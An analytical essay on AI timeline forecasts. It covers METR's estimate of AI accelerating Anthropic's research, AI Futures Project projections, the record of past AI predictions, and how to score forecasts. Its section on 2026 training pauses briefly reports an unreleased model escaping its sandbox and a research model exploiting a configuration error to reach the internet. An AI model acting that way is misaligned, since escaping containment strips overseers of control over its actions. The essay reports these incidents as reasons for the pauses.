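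One public example shows what such access can reveal. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

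The public wording was true of the central estimate, but it suggested that the estimate was much further from two than it was. METR concluded that the public document understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

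### What the AI Futures Project inferred

Five days after METR published its findings, Lifland and colleagues used them to produce new forecast dates. They first estimated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. A simple calculation gives about the same answer. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's speedup is 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.24 if progress is actually 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.6 if it is three times as fast.

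In August, Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive from their model, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026. The new estimate also put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the model or the measurement may be wrong, or the forecaster may have been unlucky. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model and found several possible ones, but reached no strong conclusions. They then estimated in several ways when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive.

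| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty |
| Extend staff reports of how much more productive AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year earlier |
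| Use a simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if software progress can compound without more chips |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods leave out any further speed-up from automation. The straight-line method gives a SAR by the end of 2027 simply because recent progress has been fast.

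The final method does include the loop, and it gives the earliest date, but it has a weakness. At most a few per cent of even Kokotajlo's simulations reached 1.7 by November, so filtering keeps only those with unusual settings. In the median remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's staff telling METR that AI mainly assists people. The remaining simulations may match the speed-up for the wrong reason, in which case the dates they give for later events would be wrong too.

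Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only the simulations that showed a speed-up of about 1.2 in May 2026. This gave a later date, because the speed-up was growing more slowly in these simulations than in most of those that matched November alone.

Three of the methods use staff reports or automation figures from Anthropic, and the filtered model uses METR's estimate for the company, so the methods do not independently confirm one another. Zvi reports that Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's automation data in a similar way and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. His result supports the arithmetic but relies on the same data.

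These results led to the forecasts that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) had a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, both assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, the earliest forecast in the group was Kokotajlo's, which gave even odds of a SAR before 2029. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

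### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

METR lists the main weaknesses of its measurement, starting with the baseline. "Twice as fast" means twice Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which METR acknowledges may have been unusually slow. If that pace was 20% below normal, the estimated speedup would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.5.

Another problem is that the index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to verify. AI learns these tasks fastest, so scores could rise quickly while the models improved more slowly at everything else. In a March 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's tests. But METR points out that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, so correcting the index wouldn't necessarily lower the estimate.

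The number and timing of models can also affect the trend. In an earlier analysis of whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI warned that more frequent releases can look like faster progress under some ways of drawing the trend. Anthropic finished three unreleased models within a few months. Adding them to a series of mostly released models could steepen the line if METR dated the new models by the end of training and the old ones by release. Zvi concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

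Several of the published doubts predate METR's report. In May 2026, Todd warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point and might reflect a one-off rise in training compute. METR's finding about training compute now addresses much of that worry. Todd also showed how average growth can appear to accelerate even when no individual company's growth does. The leading companies' combined revenue was growing faster each year, partly because Anthropic's was growing tenfold a year and made up an increasing share of the total. If Anthropic's growth held steady, the combined rate would rise towards tenfold and then level off.

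Another post from earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, traced some of the recent speed-up to the expansion of reinforcement learning, as Kokotajlo had, and predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. That expansion could be one of the non-AI causes that METR thinks mattered in late 2025. This explanation fits less well with METR's finding that the faster pace continued into October 2026, unless the expansion was still under way.

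Ramez Naam asked in September 2026 where the "intelligence explosion" was, and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His post came before METR's report, so he couldn't consider its evidence from unreleased models, but METR's study didn't cover OpenAI. Anthropic may have sped up partly by catching up with its rivals, and a company that is catching up can double its pace without the world's best AI improving twice as fast.

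METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, having changed its mind several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check the evidence on the two things that determine whether AI's speedup of AI research compounds.

The published figures also cover too short a period to show whether AI's contribution is compounding. It may be about to level off at 1.7, or it may still be rising. If it stayed at 1.7, a milestone 34 months away at the old pace would be 20 months away. Reaching it much sooner would require the contribution to keep rising, and it will take several more measurements made in the same way to show whether it is.

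## How have earlier forecasts turned out?

Some forecasts of human-level AI are old enough to check. The most famous is by Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources, dates the sentence to 1960, though people often date it to 1965. Counting from either year, the forecast had failed by the mid-1980s.

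Simon's forecast is less extreme in context than it sounds. He was explaining how people and machines would divide work, and he expected people to keep an advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had anything like HLMI in mind. Even so, Simon was wrong about what machines would be technically able to do.

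Herbert Simon's forecasts from 1957 are easier to score. In a lecture written with Allen Newell, he predicted that within ten years computers would become world chess champion and write music that critics would take seriously. The chess forecast was off by 30 years, as IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) also quotes him as saying that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", which sets no deadline.

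Deep Blue could only play chess. Many early researchers had believed that great chess playing contained the core of human intelligence, so they expected a program that mastered it to be close to mastering everything else. They were wrong about both when a program would master chess and what that would mean.

The mathematician I. J. Good changed his forecast more than once. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years.

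The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But in 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, and that forecast was also wrong.

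These men were more optimistic than many of their colleagues. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would reach adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. The first two groups were wrong, but the largest group could still be right.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered earlier failures. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. The common complaint that AI researchers have always promised human-level machines is therefore based mainly on one period of about 17 years, which ended around 1973.

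### Always twenty years away

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for patterns in a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards and gathered by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range or the median expert's answer in a survey.

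Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters most often predicted AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. This was true of 34% of the 62 forecasts they counted as expert and 39% of the 33 they counted as non-expert. Fifteen forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts seemed to add nothing. They also found little support for a popular theory that people expect AI just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

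The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached a date, and took the label "expert authority" to mean that the forecaster was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again.

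| Group | Dates 10–25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All forecasts | 36% | 22% |

The groups' forecasts no longer look alike. People who work on AGI expect it much sooner than laypeople do, though this may be because someone who thinks AGI is a century away is unlikely to spend a career on it. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but he still saw a tendency in every group except the last to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead.

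That tendency is a reason to suspect that some forecasters pick a comfortable distance into the future instead of working out a date. Most of the predicted dates had not yet passed in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could compare the predictions but couldn't test whether experts were more accurate than other people. The resemblance to failed forecasts is also weak evidence, because a forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had been fairly near when it was made.

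The sample is also narrow. Armstrong's method counts a survey as one forecast, so the 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists would count the same as one enthusiast's forecast. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a collection he examined came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, and one interviewer's contacts in 2011 and 2012.

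Armstrong and Sotala have a better argument for distrusting AGI dates, which doesn't depend on their data. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task often and quickly learn whether they were right, and AGI forecasters can do neither. Forecasting is even harder if AGI needs a new insight rather than a known amount of work. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century problem about prime numbers, and said nobody could predict when it would be solved.

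### Forecasts with scores

Short-range forecasts do provide feedback. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and the technologies behind them. The answers to 38 of those questions are now known, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how well the forecasters did.

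Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about language model benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, academic knowledge and the reading of long passages. On average, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching the scores it did at 9%, 7% and 20% respectively, while experts put it at 21%, 25% and 44%. The fourth question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

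The four results were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. The record is therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening.

The same people overestimated progress in green technology, so they didn't underestimate change in every field. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

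Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. As individuals, forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Such rules work well for rare events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions were about, but assuming no change would have failed badly on the AI questions.

Todd joined LEAP, the institute's later forecasting panel, in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his own answers and other people's with what had happened. The table also includes the median forecasts for METR's time horizon from LEAP's spring 2026 survey.

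| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3; Todd: 6 | About 3 hours by spring 2026 |
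| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic; Todd: $225 billion for frontier AI | $100 billion by July 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic |

Todd's least accurate forecasts on the panel were the two about benchmarks, even though he had expected faster progress than most of its members. He predicted that AI would reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it came close more than three years earlier. His other three forecasts are still within the ranges he gave, although he thinks his revenue figure may prove too high.

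The time-horizon forecast was probably better than Todd makes it look. Todd writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI had already reached this in April. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the starting point at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Many panelists were therefore forecasting from an outdated figure, and some of their apparent error came from the delay in publishing the measurement.

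Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, but the fast trend continued. He also misread low benchmark scores. Early progress is often closer to repeated doubling than to steady gains, so a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%, although it is natural to expect only about two more points next time.

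His conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI is convenient for him, since critics accused him in 2025 of believing company hype. He also chose which forecasts to discuss. But he published his misses, and the institute's tournament, whose questions he did not help choose, supports his conclusion.

### The open problem in mathematics

The largest miss was in research mathematics. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey forecast that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem around 2054. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems by the start of September 2026. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

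The respondents' median forecast of 2054 implied that a solution this early was very unlikely, but not impossible. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance over 30 years would mean about 2.3% a year, or roughly 4% in total by September 2026.

LEAP's experts were more open to the possibility. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%. Their question was easier to satisfy than the survey's because it also counted substantial help from AI.

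OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, that an internal system had solved the problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. According to OpenAI's proof, it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and that another model then took 17 hours to translate the result into Lean.

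Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, though the result still faced further scrutiny. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not accepted it at the time.

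A Lean check shows only that the formal proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to confirm that it is the right statement and that the written paper contains the same argument. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's paper and Lean code do not match. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Although a computer has verified a formal proof, mathematicians have not finished verifying the claim, and Todd says that could take several years.

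According to The Week's *Proof*, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, say that OpenAI's proof drew on their unpublished work, which OpenAI denies. The dispute hardly affects the forecasts, because the two men had also used an OpenAI model.

A second result has been checked further. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, found with the help of Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, two organisations that support Lean and its main mathematics library certified that the proof was correct and that the formal statement really was the Riemann hypothesis. Whether the formal statement matches the hypothesis is part of what people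 must check by hand.

The Riemann proof seems to meet LEAP's condition of substantial help from AI. It is less clear that AI solved the problem, which is what AI Impacts asked about, because a mathematician directed the work, though Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Either way, a problem that Armstrong and Sotala had chosen as an example of unpredictability seems to have been solved about 28 years before the survey's median date.

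### How AI 2027 has done

Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* contains enough dated numbers for its authors to grade it. They first judged that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

The scenario came out in April 2025. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it places in April 2027 would happen in about May 2028. At 70% it would happen in February 2028, and at 90% in June 2027. These dates assume a constant pace, which is doubtful because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over research.

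Progress somewhat slower than in AI 2027 was to be expected, because the scenario followed its authors' single most likely date rather than their medians, which were later. Progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace is consistent with the median of 2028 that Kokotajlo held when it came out. Revenue, however, grew faster than the scenario predicted. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

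The grades are limited because the forecasters assessed their own work and because a single figure for pace averages quantities that moved at different speeds. The most important forecasts in *AI 2027*, about what happens once AI can do AI research itself, cannot be graded yet.

### What company leaders said

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026 the website had judged five of them, one as a hit and four as misses. The hit concerned AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, on which the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had a bet with Paul Christiano. The verdicts on the misses depend a lot on the predictions' exact wording.

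In March 2025, Dario Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The website counts the 90% forecast as a miss. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The forecast was clearly too early for the world's software, but at Anthropic it may have come true less than a year late. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they were still writing as much by hand, AI wrote about seven-eighths of the total. This rough inference fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders expect within six months tends to take six to 18 months.

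Elon Musk's forecast turned out worse. In spring 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, and Musk seems to agree, since in January 2026 he moved the date at least a year later.

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger also counts this as a miss. That is fair if Altman meant it as a prediction, since AI was helping with under 6% of work tasks at the end of the year. But a statement that something may happen can hardly be wrong if taken literally.

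Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who was not running a company, made the fourth missed forecast. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously be better at the job within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks him wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, which is what he predicted.

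Lists like this one make forecasters look worse than they are. AI Forecast Ledger says it picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. Predictions with early dates also settle first, while Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about ten years away is still marked as pending on the same list.

Sceptics have made mistakes that look just as bad. In 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes called the Millennium problems "totally inaccessible to computers", according to The Week. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

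### Benchmarks came early and replacement came late

Since 2022, AI has mostly reached benchmark scores sooner than forecasters expected. Benchmarks consist of tasks with checkable answers, which AI learns fastest. Forecasts of when AI would take over people's work have more often been too early. To replace a radiologist, a hospital needs more than a system with a higher score on a test of reading scans. The system must also handle unusual cases, a regulator must allow it, and someone must take responsibility for mistakes.

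AI revenue and the share of work done with AI help both grew faster than most forecasters expected, so the split isn't simply between what AI can do and how much people use it. People quickly adopted AI as a tool but were slow to replace workers with it. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he says they were right.

The recent record is some reason to expect a SAR sooner than most people think, because much of the work a SAR would do has checkable results. It is a weaker reason to move up forecasts of milestones that cover every occupation, such as FAOL, because these require AI to handle all the awkward parts of a job that benchmarks leave out.

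Simon's 1957 forecast about chess, a narrow test, was 30 years too early. Recent forecasters have made the opposite mistake, expecting machines to pass several tests years later than they did. We can't infer from either mistake how far a machine that passes such a test is from general intelligence.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the tournament participants who forecast most accurately over two or three years shared a view of the distant future. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and compared their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

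The best short-range forecasters do not share a long-range view that others could adopt. Short-range skill may still help over longer periods, since nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. The comparison was also about risks rather than dates for AGI, and only a few of the settled questions were about AI, so someone could have scored well overall while getting every AI question wrong.

Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters famous, and his colleagues checked forecasts that specialists and generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. The specialists did better at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes, where specialists had no advantage at short range. These results suggest that people can forecast some subjects with skill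 decades ahead.

AGI is hard to compare with either. Tetlock's team deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, and specialists could learn from past cases of countries acquiring nuclear weapons, but there are no past cases of AGI. AI specialists' lead in short-range forecasting is also too small to settle who deserves trust. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave all four AI results higher probabilities than superforecasters did, but both groups thought each result was less likely than not.

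Superforecasters now give earlier dates than experts do on some AI questions. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert said 2030 and the public said 2037. Superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes that AI has been improving faster on tests like these than they thought, but they still put AGI in the 2040s.

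## Why does the passing of time say so little about who is right?

Suppose two people make forecasts at the start of 2027. One gives AGI even odds of arriving within three years and the other within 23, so their median dates are the start of 2030 and the start of 2050. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, that will be very weak evidence against the faster forecaster, who gave that outcome a 50% chance, though many people will say that the forecaster was wrong.

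This calculation assumes that each forecaster gives AGI the same chance of arriving every year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The faster forecaster sees a 50% chance of three years passing without AGI. The chance of one year passing without it is then the cube root of a half, or 79.4%, which leaves a 20.6% chance of AGI each year. The slower forecaster sees a 50% chance of 23 years passing without AGI, which gives a yearly chance of 3.0%.

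Dividing the probabilities that two forecasters gave an outcome shows how strongly it favours one forecaster over the other. The one who expects AGI later gave a 91.4% chance to three years without it, and the one who expects it sooner gave 50%, so that outcome favours the later forecast by 1.8 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now be 65% confident in the one who expects AGI later.

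| Outcome | Faster forecaster's probability | Slower forecaster's probability | Which forecaster it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2027 | 20.6% | 3.0% | Faster, 7 to 1 |
| No AGI by the end of 2029 | 50% | 91.4% | Slower, 1.8 to 1 |
| No AGI by the end of 2031 | 31.5% | 86.0% | Slower, 2.7 to 1 |
| No AGI by the end of 2036 | 9.9% | 74.0% | Slower, 7.5 to 1 |
| No AGI by mid-2038 | 7.0% | 70.7% | Slower, 10 to 1 |

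Each year without AGI multiplies the odds in favour of the slower forecaster by 1.22 (97.0 ÷ 79.4), so they take about eleven and a half years to reach 10 to 1. An early arrival is much stronger evidence. An arrival as late as 2036, more than six years after the faster forecaster's median date, would still slightly favour that forecaster.

The result changes if the faster forecaster has a more definite date in mind. Instead of a constant yearly chance, the forecast could be a bell curve centred on the start of 2030, with about two-thirds of the probability within a year on either side. The odds at the end of 2029 would still be 1.8 to 1, because any forecast has half its probability left at its median date. But they would reach nearly 6 to 1 a year later and 38 to 1 a year after that. AGI in 2027 would no longer favour the faster forecaster, since this curve gives it only about a 2% chance.

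Published forecasts are rarely so peaked. Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder (AC) left a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. Even a rival who was certain that it would never arrive would have to wait until 2085 to be ahead by 10 to 1. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, and there has been no slowdown, even the most confident sceptic will be ahead by only 1.5 to 1, because Christiano gave that outcome a two-thirds chance.

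### What a score for one event can show

One event can't show how well calibrated a forecaster is. AGI will either have arrived by a given date or not, so the observed frequency will be 100% or 0%. Only forecasters who had been certain of the correct outcome would match it, and they would look perfectly calibrated even if they had guessed. Ten events wouldn't help much. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent events a 10% chance each, there is a 35% chance that none of them happens and a 26% chance that two or more do.

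A scoring rule can at least grade a single forecast, by turning the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. If someone believes the probability is p but says q, the score they should expect is:

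p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The second is the penalty for reporting q instead of p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Under a rule without this property, a forecaster could gain by exaggerating.

Suppose one forecaster expects AGI soon and gives a 50% chance that it arrives by the end of 2029, while another expects it later and gives 8.6%. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25 and 0.007. If it does, they are 0.25 and 0.83. The second forecaster's confidence therefore leads to a better score if AGI doesn't arrive, but a much worse one if it does.

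But the forecaster with the better score didn't necessarily give the better probability. The slower forecaster would get the better score 91.4% of the time if the true chance was 8.6%, as that forecaster said, but would still get it half the time if the true chance was 50%, as the faster forecaster said. A better score for the slower forecaster is therefore 1.8 times as likely if the slower forecaster was right than if the faster one was, which is the same weak evidence as before.

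The winner can also depend on the deadline in the question. If AGI arrives in 2033, the slower forecaster wins on whether it would arrive by the end of 2029, but the faster forecaster easily wins on whether it would arrive by the end of 2033, with a score of 0.04 against 0.66. Adding up the scores for every possible deadline stops anyone from choosing a convenient one, but the total still depends on a single arrival.

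### Did the pauses of 2026 break the conditions?

All of this assumes that the forecasts' conditions were met. AI Impacts assumes no major disruption to science in its date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It lists no examples, but a world war that closed most laboratories would presumably count. Lifland and colleagues' condition is easier to break. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and the leading companies deliberately slowed down several times in 2026.

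OpenAI did so first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

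Anthropic's delay is longer and didn't follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller-scale research is continuing, which will make up for some of the lost time, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January.

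Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic finished three unreleased models between July and October. If it had waited after each one, its researchers would have spent up to six weeks working without the newest model. They would have lost much less than six weeks of research, because they could have kept working with an older model.

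AI Impacts' condition clearly still holds, since science continues, and the AI Futures Project's probably does too. The project's straight-line extrapolation gave July or September 2027 as the date for a SAR. If the whole industry lost six weeks and never made up the time, even the later date would move only to about November. Lifland and colleagues also knew about OpenAI's pauses when they published, and they want a much bigger slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

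But they don't say how much slowing down counts as "substantial". Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If development slowed by six weeks and 2027 ended without a SAR, a defender of the forecast could quote him to argue that the condition had failed, while a critic could argue that six weeks is too short to count.

A forecast that depends on a condition is neither right nor wrong if the condition isn't met. That exemption is fair only if the forecaster wrote down the condition beforehand, such as "No leading company stops its largest training runs for more than three months." Forecasters can also estimate the chance of a slowdown. Someone might give a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and 20% with one, and give the slowdown itself a 30% chance. The overall forecast is then 48% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%),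 which people can score whatever the companies do.

Cancelling forecasts also makes the remaining record misleading, because slowdowns are more likely when progress is fast. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave AI's rapid progress since the summer as one of two things that had convinced him to slow down. If AI comes close to a SAR in 2027, companies or governments may well stop development, and nobody will be able to score a forecast of a SAR that year. If progress is disappointing, they won't bother to stop it, and the forecast will count as a miss. A forecaster who was right about the technology could therefore have mostly misses on record.

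### Which version of a forecast should count?

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and December 2030 a year later, and by November 2026 he expected superintelligence in 2027. The AI Futures Project infers a median of about 2070 from a forecast he made in 2018, and Lifland's median in 2021 was 2060. If AGI arrives in 2028, an admirer could cite Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast of 2028, and a critic could cite almost any of his others.

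When people revise their forecasts, forecasting tournaments commonly score the forecast that stood on each day and average the results. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 50% for a year, then at 30% for six months and 60% for the next six. If AGI arrives by the deadline, the three forecasts have Brier scores of 0.25, 0.49 and 0.16, and their average, weighted by time, is 0.29. Scoring only the last forecast would ignore the 18 months in which people may have relied on the earlier ones.

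Daily scoring also rewards people for changing their minds promptly. Zvi thinks many of the revisions in November 2026 made up for earlier failures to update. If so, the new forecasts may be good, but the forecasters' average scores should still be worse because of the months they spent catching up.

A forecaster can give a later date without having changed their mind. If the faster forecaster in the example still believes in a 20.6% yearly chance at the start of 2030, the median is again three years away, so the new date is 2033. The forecaster's view of AI progress is the same as before, though critics would call this moving the goalposts. Kokotajlo's dates moved by roughly three and a half years during 2025, and the passing of time explains only about a year of that, while the rest was a real change of view.

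His recorded median moved four times that year, always later. A run in one direction can mean that a forecaster is updating too slowly, since anyone who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it immediately. But four moves are too few to be sure. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. Some drift to later dates is also normal when AGI hasn't arrived.

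### The most likely year is not the median

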